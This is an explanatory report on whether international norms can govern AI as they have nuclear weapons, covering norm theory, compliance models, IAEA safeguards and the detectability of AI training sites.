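# International norms as a tool of AI governance, compared with nuclear norms

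## What international norms are and what governance by state intent means

An international norm is a shared expectation among states about proper behaviour, whether or not it appears in any law. Since 1945 governments have used norms, alongside treaties, inspections and military threats, to limit who has nuclear weapons and to discourage anyone from using them. Some governments and researchers now want norms for artificial intelligence (AI) too. One proposed norm would require a human to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, and another would require a human to approve the targets that a weapon attacks. Governments could enforce some limits on AI by denying equipment, such as advanced computer chips, to states that break them. Other limits would last only as long as each government chose to respect them. If norms matter at all, they may matter most for these limits.

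### What makes an expectation a norm

Political scientists largely agree that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", as *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines it. "Identity" here means membership of a group whose opinion counts, such as the members of the United Nations (UN) or the states that own nuclear weapons.

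A standard becomes a norm only when the group shares it. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, warns would-be rule-makers that announcing a rule does not create a norm. Her example is spying on foreign companies for commercial gain. The United States spoke out against it, but a norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 group of large economies signed on. States may resent a norm and still conform to keep their standing in the group, much as people wear neckties when the occasion demands.

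Researchers cannot observe a shared belief directly, so they look for indirect evidence of it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the disapproval that follows a breach and to the excuses that governments offer. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of an emerging norm against mines, because without such a norm there would have been nothing to explain. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish a norm from the conduct it governs. If "the norm against nuclear use" simply meant that no one uses nuclear weapons, it would be circular to say that the norm prevents their use. Neither one violation nor years of compliance is therefore enough to show whether a norm exists.

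Norms also vary in strength. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, without weighing the consequences. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, applies the word to the first use of nuclear weapons, meaning use by a state that has not itself suffered a nuclear attack. She does so because the prohibition concerns a grave danger and draws a bright line between use and non-use, and because leaders have talked of a taboo since the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of restraint. She concedes that the taboo is odd, since it allows some states to own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them.

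Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition*, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. A real taboo forbids even discussion of breaking it, whereas nuclear-armed states have written strategies that call for nuclear use in certain circumstances, and their leaders considered it in several crises. Paul prefers the term "tradition" of non-use, which rests on the damage a user's reputation would suffer and which governments could abandon if circumstances pushed them to. Paul has a point that nuclear use is not strictly "unthinkable", since governments have planned for it. The choice of word matters because a tradition that depends on reputation restrains a government only to the extent that it cares about its reputation.

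### Treaties, declarations, habits and deterrence

Writers on policy often call other things that can restrain a state norms too. Of these, treaties are the easiest to distinguish from norms. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The central nuclear example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote complete disarmament and encourage cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States may keep their weapons pending disarmament, and every other party promises not to acquire any. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty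 fails to reach agreement* (2026) counts 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. The treaty obliges its parties to open their nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which is responsible for verification, or checking whether states keep their commitments.

A policy declaration is a government's public statement of what it will or will not do. For example, the nuclear powers have declared that they will not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that have none. Diplomats call these promises negative security assurances, and Tannenwald classes them as political declarations. Such declarations can help a norm develop because other states can hold a government to what it has said. But each declaration expresses the position of the government that made it, often with exceptions, and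 becomes part of a norm only if others come to routinely expect the same conduct.

A habit is conduct that people repeat without feeling bound to. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record alone could reflect habit, luck or fear as easily as conviction. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, faced this problem when the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court noted that states were "profoundly divided" on whether fifty years of non-use expressed a belief that the law required it, and declined to find such a belief. Habits can become norms as people come to expect what they have always seen.

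Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response whose harm would outweigh the gain from the act. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each answer a nuclear attack with another, which gave both a reason for restraint whether or not they considered such an attack improper. But deterrence does not fully explain nuclear restraint. Paul notes that nuclear-armed states have also refrained from using nuclear weapons against countries that could not retaliate in kind, even when tempted to do so.

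In practice, these restraints mix. A government may hold back because it thinks an act is wrong, because it fears retaliation, or because it expects other governments to condemn it. The last motive is self-interested, but it depends on other governments sharing a norm. For this reason, *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on research into the non-use of nuclear weapons, objects to classifying every explanation as either "rationalist" or "normative". The definitions distinguish the concepts but do not settle which restraint was at work in a given crisis.

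### Norms without law, and law without norms

The restraint on nuclear use shows that a norm can exist without a law behind it. The International Court of Justice found, by eleven votes to three, that international law contains no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons. It also found that using them would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but the judges split seven to seven and the president had to cast the deciding vote. The court could not decide whether use would be unlawful for a state defending its survival. The General Assembly has repeatedly passed resolutions calling nuclear use illegal, and the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against them. The expectation of non-use persisted despite this legal disagreement, so Tannenwald calls the taboo a *de facto* norm.

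The reverse also happens. Finnemore mentions Saudi Arabia, a party to the UN convention against discrimination towards women, to show that signing a treaty does not prove a shared belief. The nearest nuclear case is disarmament. The NPT obliges the five recognised nuclear states to pursue it, and the judges in 1996 agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith and conclude the negotiations. Thirty years later, some nuclear-armed states are enlarging their arsenals, and New START, the last treaty that capped Russian and American strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The obligation is still legally binding, but the expectation behind it looks weak among the states that have the weapons.

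The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since January 2021 and bans the weapons outright, is harder to classify. It had 75 parties and a further 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The ban may well be a norm as well as a law among its members, but it is neither for the governments whose conduct it aims to change.

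### Capability and intent

Governance by capability control makes a rule physically difficult to break by restricting the materials, equipment or chips that a forbidden act would need. Governance by state intent relies on governments deciding to keep the rule. State intent means what a government has decided to do with a capability that it has or could acquire.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of capability control. A state without highly enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build a bomb, whatever its leaders want. Producing, buying or stealing the material takes time, during which other governments may notice and intervene. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that is fissile, meaning that it can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb needs about 90 per cent, while a 2015 agreement with Iran, now defunct, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent.

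Suppose a state owns a fleet of armed drones and an AI model that can recognise targets. Its commanders can require an officer to approve every strike, or they can drop the requirement. Both options use the same drones, model and explosives. Dropping the requirement takes no scarce material that another government could withhold, so the state decides for itself.

The contrast is one of degree, because capability control also relies on consent. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran, a party to the NPT, has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Before those strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In November 2026, the agency said it could no longer rule out that some of Iran's declared material had been used for other purposes,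 according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Inspections require a government's consent, but a lack of uranium constrains a state even after it expels the inspectors.

Nuclear policy has always included matters beyond the reach of inspectors. One is nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns of an attack and orders or prevents nuclear use. Each state decides who may give the order. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons in emergencies when they could not reach him (Union of Concerned Scientists, *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*). A government could now delegate part of this process to software. In 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a statement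 that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) lists among China's positions on military AI. The statement is a policy declaration, so keeping to it depends on each state's intent.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, as the drones in the example would if the officer stepped aside. Most proposals for limiting such weapons call for human control, meaning that people make a specified decision or can effectively stop it. People disagree about how much control this requires. An officer might have to approve each strike, or might only watch a screen with the power to interrupt, so two governments can both endorse human control and expect quite different conduct. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states had no shared understanding of human control in nuclear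 matters and concluded that this was holding back the development of norms.

Capability control for AI is most likely to work when applied to compute, the computing hardware and processing time needed to train and run AI systems. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and their expected successors, takes a great deal of compute to train. Governments can therefore slow a state that wants to build such a system by restricting the supply of chips. They have much less influence over how a state uses a model it already has.

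### The claim about norms and state intent

Rupal Jain writes in a blog post, *Nuclear Proliferation x AI Governance* (2024), that "norms remain important because AI Governance relies so heavily on state intent". Jain compares this with "the Nuclear puzzle" but gives no argument for the claim, so the sentence is a useful summary of the idea but not evidence for it. Jain also recommends "chips-first regulation", which would be capability control, reasoning that the chips for advanced AI are scarce and trackable and that compute could be a choke point, as enriched uranium and plutonium are for bombs.

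The claim rests on two assumptions. The first is that limits on AI depend more on what governments choose than on what they can obtain, which is plausible for the approval of drone strikes and less so for the training of the largest models. The second is that norms influence what governments choose. If they do not, a limit that relies on state intent is weak, and calling it a norm does not make it stronger. Settling the second assumption requires evidence of how states have behaved under norms, which is why the nuclear record is relevant.

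Finnemore observes that governments do not monopolise cyber technology as they do nuclear weapons. The same is true of AI, much of which private companies build and sell. State intent in AI therefore includes what a government permits its companies to do as well as what it orders its own forces to do.

### Having, testing and using

A norm may cover possessing a technology, testing it or using it, and the three kinds of rule have fared differently. The NPT covers possession. It forbids nuclear weapons to most of its parties but tolerates them in five, and nine states own them today. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers test explosions, and in 2026 diplomats were discussing the risk that Russia, China and the United States would resume them. The nuclear taboo, or tradition of non-use, covers use in war, and no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The International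 Court of Justice deliberately distinguished these rules, holding that treaties on possession and testing might foreshadow a ban on use but did not amount to one. States can accept a strict rule on using a weapon while refusing one on owning it, as the nuclear powers have done for decades.

Some proposals for AI combine the types. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford, argues that non-proliferation together with "norms-of-use" is the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military implications. The paper calls this approach NPT+ and adds that non-proliferation may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

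The ideas of having and using a weapon apply fairly directly to AI. A state may build or acquire an advanced model, and it may then let that model choose targets or advise on a nuclear launch. The idea of testing applies less well. A nuclear test explosion helps a state develop its weapons and shows others that they work, so a norm against testing slows the arms competition. But developers also test AI models to find out whether they are dangerous, so a norm on testing advanced AI might well require testing, whereas the nuclear norm forbids it.

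## How a norm changes what a state does

If a limit on AI lasts only as long as governments choose to keep it, a norm has to influence the people who make that choice. Officials may comply because they fear for their state's reputation or expect a rival to retaliate. Both sides may settle on a limit because it is easy to recognize. Courts or voters may press the government to comply, the armed forces may have trained to follow the rule, or nobody may think of breaking it. Several of these influences usually operate at once, but they fail in different ways.

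### Reputation and reciprocity

A state that breaks a rule damages its reputation with other governments and then finds it harder to win trust on other matters. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three reasons why leaders care about their state's reputation. Foreign approval helps them govern, because citizens judge a government partly by what other countries say about it. Leaders also want to show that their state belongs to the group, and they want to think well of themselves. If so, the states least sure of their standing should be the most eager to conform. Amy Gurowitz, whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite, argued that Japan was more open than Germany to norms on refugees because it felt insecure about its political leadership.

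The evidence for belonging and self-esteem as motives comes largely from psychological research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that it is difficult to generalise from a person to a state. Concern for reputation does not restrain a state when nobody sees the breach, or when the governments whose opinion it values do not mind.

Reciprocity requires less goodwill. Each state keeps the rule as long as the other does, and returns to its old conduct if the other cheats. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, model this with two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 per cent and could agree to lower it. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. In its simplest form, the condition under which cheating does not pay is

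G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

G is the gain from cheating once, L is what the cheater loses in each period of punishment, n is the number of such periods, and δ is how much a government values the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.95, the value in the tariff model, the prospect of two periods of punishment is equivalent to an immediate loss of about 1.85 times L, and even permanent punishment is equivalent to only 19 times L. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the treaty. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but no threat can deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

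Retaliation is more complicated in practice. Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, notes that a single violation may not justify the burden of a response, and that the response can hurt states that have kept the rule. Some rules are also awkward to enforce in kind. If a rival carried out unsupervised drone strikes, a state that retaliated by removing its own officers from the decision would be abandoning the rule too.

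### Conspicuous lines

Two sides that cannot negotiate may still settle on a limit because it stands out to both of them. Economists call such a limit a focal point. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), applies to war much the same reasoning he had earlier applied to bargaining. During the Korean War, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before bombing American targets, and the United States did not bomb airbases in China. The touchdowns had little military purpose, but China used them to observe a border everyone could recognise. A limit of "only a few raids into China" would have left both sides arguing about how many were too many.

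The same reasoning favours "no nuclear use" over "no large nuclear weapons". By the end of the 1950s, the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional explosives, and some military planners thought the small ones should be exempt from the taboo. Opponents replied that once anyone had used a small one, there would be no natural stopping place. They called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak. They also opposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill by radiation with comparatively little blast. They argued that commanders would be more tempted to use it because it seemed less destructive, and that its use would blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. The Carter administration did not put it into production after an anti-nuclear reaction.

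A threshold of this kind depends on people continuing to recognize it. Schelling warns that a government that dislikes a threshold can cross it when little is at stake, so that crossing it later seems normal. He cites McGeorge Bundy, who wrote a history of nuclear decisions, as suggesting that Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, hoped to do this with the atomic bomb.

By Schelling's reasoning, a norm should be harder to keep when the conduct it governs has no obvious line. "Appropriate human control" over targeting is an example because control is a matter of degree, whereas "no nuclear launch without a human order" sets a fairly conspicuous line.

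### Pressure at home

An international norm gives a government's domestic critics something to cite. Finnemore and Sikkink describe campaigners with little support at home who use foreign standards to strengthen their case. Courts can go further and make an outside rule binding on a government. Downs and colleagues write that European Community law became part of the member states' domestic law, and that these states gave the European Court of Justice more power to punish breaches as they integrated more deeply.

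Finnemore and Sikkink use two cases to show that professional training can help a norm or block it. When Mediterranean states agreed to clean up their sea, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. But at the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the benefits. The engineers who build military AI and the lawyers who review new weapons could likewise help or block a norm.

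Domestic pressure can also push a government into breaking a rule. The United States restricted sugar imports, and Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, to satisfy domestic protectionists despite world trade rules. Between the world wars, domestic politics discouraged American officials from responding to known or suspected Japanese breaches of a naval treaty. Domestic pressure is probably least effective at making a government follow a norm where that government controls its courts and press, which limits its value for any AI norm that must restrain China or Russia.

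### Doctrine, training and procedure

Armed forces turn general rules into equipment, drills and orders, so the options a commander has ready in a crisis reflect decisions made years before. After the first Geneva Convention, which protected the wounded and medical staff, the International Committee of the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers.

Military planning can also reflect a restraint that a government denies. In 1962, the Kennedy administration began a campaign for expensive conventional forces in Europe so that NATO could fight without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially held that any European war would be nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in such a war. Schelling regards this as arms control that neither side acknowledged. The Soviet spending may reflect a fear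 of escalation more than a sense that using nuclear weapons would be improper, but either way the aircraft gave Soviet commanders a non-nuclear option.

Doctrine restrains a government most when the doctrine is slow to change. Building a conventional air force and training its crews takes years, whereas a government could almost immediately drop a requirement that an officer approve drone strikes.

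### Consequences and appropriateness

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguish two ways of deciding. Officials following a logic of consequences ask what each option would bring them, while those following a logic of appropriateness ask what a state like theirs does in such a situation. Internalisation is the process by which officials come to follow a norm without weighing the alternative. For example, few people now debate whether slavery is useful or whether armies should spare medical staff.

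Schelling compares Eisenhower's attitudes to nuclear weapons and poison gas. In 1955, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The same argument would have covered gas in the Second World War, yet as far as anyone knows Eisenhower never proposed using it when he commanded the Allied forces in Europe. Perhaps the idea did not occur to him, but he also had reason to fear that Germany would reply with gas, so his silence does not show whether a norm restrained him. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that internalised norms are generally hard to detect because nobody discusses them.

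Internalisation can fail when roles conflict. A president may feel bound both as the leader of a law-abiding state and as the protector of a country under attack, and the logic of appropriateness does not determine which role comes first. It also offers little guidance on new norms, since people are still arguing about what is appropriate. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore reject a strict choice between calculation and conviction, and point out that campaigners calculate how to change other people's convictions.

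### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink arrange these influences in a sequence of emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges because particular people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, promote it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was one. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they usually need states to write the norm into international rules, which define what counts as a violation.

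A cascade begins when enough states have accepted the norm for others to follow without much pressure at home. Governments that already accept the norm praise those that conform and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely begins before a third of all states have adopted the norm. It took from 1848 until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of the total, to give women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines reached 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 states had accepted the treaty by December.

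They present the estimate as tentative and admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. Both examples are also successes identified in hindsight, so they cannot show how many norms reached a third of states and then stalled.

Which states adopt a norm matters more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban. France and Britain both produced mines, and their support for the treaty in mid-1997 probably helped to start the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, since the mine ban spread without the United States.

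The nuclear ban treaty shows why it matters which states join, as well as how many. The treaty cannot achieve its purpose without the nuclear-armed states. All of them have stayed out, even though more than a third of the UN's members have joined, which by numbers alone could already have started a cascade.

A norm's content may also affect whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear rules do better than complex ones, and that norms protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm spread especially well between cultures. Many of the people who campaigned successfully against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol never reached a tipping point. Richard Price doubts that content explains so much. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, and that the ban on them was easier to sustain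 because people associated them with poison, which states had already prohibited.

### Norm development for military AI

In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) apply the norm life cycle to 13 international initiatives on AI, seven of them specifically military. They consider norm development still at an early stage and judge the proposed norms by three conditions. A norm is adoptable if important states could accept it given their interests and values. It is verifiable if others can establish whether states comply, and enforceable if others can respond when states do not. Enforcement here includes public condemnation, export controls and technical limits built into a weapon.

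They identify six obstacles:

- AI covers so many technologies and uses that negotiators must first agree on what they are regulating.
- Software and data are easy to copy, and many chips have both civilian and military uses.
- Private companies do much of the design and production, which makes responsibility difficult to assign.
- Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon is using AI.
- Governments fear losing an advantage to their rivals.
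- The technology develops faster than governments can make policy.

Sweijs and Romansky rate the principle that military AI must comply with international law as highly adoptable but hard to verify and enforce, because states have not agreed on criteria or red lines. They also think states could readily adopt norms on reliability and on reducing bias. They are more doubtful about "governability", the requirement that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. They rate norms on explaining and tracing a system's outputs as moderately adoptable, with better prospects for inspection.

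These ratings are judgements based on documents and earlier research. Sweijs and Romansky measured an initiative's attention to a principle by how much of the text was about that principle and in what detail. This shows what governments are willing to write down, which may differ from what their forces do. Sweijs and Romansky warn of "norm signalling", in which a state claims to support a norm to improve its reputation or gain access to discussions without changing its conduct.

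Some of the norms that are easiest to adopt require things that governments have reason to want anyway. Commanders want reliable weapons, and states have already accepted the law of war. High compliance with such norms would therefore be weak evidence of their influence.

### The selection objection

Downs and colleagues make this a general objection to optimism about international rules. They criticize scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who found that states usually keep their agreements with little enforcement. They call these scholars the managerial school because the scholars treat breaches as problems to manage through consultation, assistance and openness. The managerial school attributes most breaches to unclear wording, lack of capacity or uncontrollable social and economic change.

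The objection accepts that compliance is high but disputes what it means. If states sign only what they already meant to do, they will comply almost perfectly and the agreement will have changed almost nothing. A school board member could misread concert results in a similar way. Suppose one district cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent, and they make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras in another district. She might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces.

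Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The American–Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s look shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first round of talks froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The treaty from the second round still allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

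More ambitious agreements seem to need more enforcement. As trade rules became stricter, governments gave the World Trade Organization an almost automatic procedure for authorising retaliation, something its predecessor had authorised only once. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded a great deal, and unclear wording cannot explain all of the many violations that followed. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000.

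The objection applies to unwritten norms as well as treaties. If no government currently wants to let software launch its nuclear weapons, universal compliance with a norm against doing so would be weak evidence that the norm restrains anyone.

### Replies, and evidence that could settle the matter

Some deep agreements have succeeded with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons, and that the START agreement cut Soviet and American strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. They respond that the transformation of the Soviet system may explain these cuts better than the treaties do. This explanation is plausible for START, which was signed in the Soviet Union's last months. It is less convincing for the 1987 missile treaty, although Soviet policy was already changing by then.

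The managerial scholars also reply that openness alone can deter cheating, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from it. Downs and colleagues answer that discovery matters mainly because of how others react. The two positions are closer than they seem if that reaction can be a loss of trust as well as a formal penalty.

A more basic reply is that a norm may have shaped what a state "already meant to do". After 1930, countries gave women the vote without the domestic campaigns that had been necessary before, which suggests that the international standard had changed what governments wanted. Looking at a state's intent only when it signs would miss that influence. But this reply is weak without evidence from before a government's wishes formed, because anyone can claim that an earlier norm caused them.

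Shallow commitments may become deep, because a promise that is easy to keep today could restrain a later government that faces a war, a new technology or a stronger rival. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with modest agreements, but they argue persuasively that success with easy rules does not prove that hard ones will hold without enforcement.

To separate a norm's effect from prior intent, researchers need to know what a state was planning before it accepted the norm. Procurement plans and budgets can provide a baseline, as they do for the missile launchers of the 1970s, though Downs and colleagues admit that any such estimate is crude. The most informative evidence comes from later periods when the rule becomes hard to keep. Private records from those periods are better evidence than public statements, because officials have less reason to cite a norm insincerely in private. Researchers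 can also compare similar states inside and outside an agreement, as statistical studies of the NPT try to do, or test norms against rival explanations, as Jeffrey Legro did for restraint in wartime.

Outsiders may not know what a state was doing with military AI before it accepted a norm, or whether it did anything differently afterwards. Sweijs and Romansky note that a weapon can switch between modes with and without AI, or receive new software after an inspection.

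## Why norms carry more weight when violations are hard to detect

The tariff formula assumed that each country would notice if the other cheated, but many breaches of a limit on AI would be harder to notice. If a state stopped requiring an officer to approve its drone strikes, the drones would look the same as before, and its rivals might never find out. Fear of their reaction would then do little to deter the government, so its own unwillingness to break the rule would matter more. A simple game gives an idea of how much more.

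### A game with hidden violations

The game is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Two states have accepted a norm. In each period, perhaps a year, a government can either comply or secretly violate the norm. Its rival complies until it detects a breach, and after that never complies again. There are no false alarms. Five quantities matter:

- B is what the government gains in each period from a hidden violation.
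- L is what it loses in each period once the norm has collapsed.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that the rival discovers a violation in a given period.
- d is the weight that the government gives to the next period, written δ in the tariff model.
- c is the internal cost that the government feels in breaking the norm, in the same units as B.

Count the payoff when both sides comply as zero. A government that violates the norm for one period immediately gets B − c. If the rival detects the breach, the government loses L in every later period. Valued from today, those losses add up to L(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals dL/(1 − d). They follow only with probability q, so the expected loss is q times that sum. Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

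B − c ≤ q·dL/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

d·q·L ≥ (1 − d)(B − c)

The same condition applies to a government that plans to cheat indefinitely. It faces the same choice in each period until someone catches it, so if cheating once is not worth the risk, neither is cheating repeatedly.

If d is 0.9, L is 2 and c is zero, the permanent collapse of the norm is a loss of 18 in today's terms. In that case, q must be at least 0.11 if B is 2, and at least 0.94 if B is 17. If B is more than 18, even certain detection is not enough.

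With the same values of d and L, the condition becomes c ≥ B − 18q, which gives the smallest internal cost that would secure compliance:

| Detection probability (q) | Smallest c if B = 2 | Smallest c if B = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

When a violation offers little benefit, a slight reluctance to commit it makes up for poor detection. But when the benefit (B) is 17 and the chance of detection (q) is 0.1, officials' reluctance (c) must reach 15.2, which is almost as large as the benefit itself. If q is zero, the violator's loss from the norm's collapse (L) drops out of the formula. Even a catastrophic loss would then not deter the violator, and only reluctance could secure compliance.

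In this sense, norms carry more weight when violations are hard to detect. But the game does not make c larger when q is smaller, so a norm can be the only restraint on a government and still be too weak to prevent a violation.

The game simplifies a good deal. Real rivals often forgive or barely respond, which lowers L. They also punish honest states over false alarms, which reduces the reward for honesty. Nobody can measure c, let alone in the same units as a military advantage. The formula is much more useful for showing the direction of each quantity's effect than for predicting what a particular government will do.

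### Detecting the diversion of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors can plan for a chosen detection probability because they know roughly how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more), 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235.

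The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming everything else is ready. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take seven to ten days, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors therefore make the most frequent visits to the material that could be converted fastest. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

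The routine resembles an audit. The operator of a plant measures its material and keeps records, the state reports the totals, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. They count and weigh items, check seals and cameras, and measure a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in store, D is the number a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency is willing to accept. Suppose a store holds 100 drums with 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in each. A state would have to empty five of them. Inspectors must check 13 drums for an even chance of opening at least one empty drum, and 37 for a 90 per cent chance. In the game, the agency can therefore raise q by checking more items.

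In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, covering 190 states. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal.

A state can still try to cheat. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. In plants that handle powders or liquids, a state might also hide the removal of material within normal measurement uncertainty.

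The best-known failure of nuclear inspections came in the 1980s, when Iraq, a party to the NPT, worked secretly on enriching uranium while inspectors checked the material it had declared. Inspectors sampling drums in a declared store could not detect a plant that Iraq had never declared, and the extent of the programme became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept on top of ordinary inspections. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories can test for single particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

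Detection also depends on access. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran held more than ten significant quantities of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had not hit, but the IAEA (2025) still described the status of Iran's enriched uranium as an urgent problem. The one-month detection goal has had little practical effect for that stock.

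Detection does not fully explain why most states forgo nuclear weapons, but it gives a government tempted to build them a reason to expect trouble before it has one.

### What AI leaves for outsiders to see

A large training run needs a bulky physical site, somewhat like a uranium plant. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. These need buildings, electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small such a site can become before outsiders can no longer detect it, measuring size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

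A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or chillers that look oddly large on a fairly small building, so satellites can usually pick it out. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

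Those results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret state cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Sales records help narrow the possibilities. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

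Research leaves much less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) draws on a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher calls that amount of hardware "effectively undetectable" but adds that researchers often need far larger experiments to find out which ideas still work at scale.

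Using a finished model is even harder to detect. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few. Models are also easy to copy. The largest openly available ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a state that had deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

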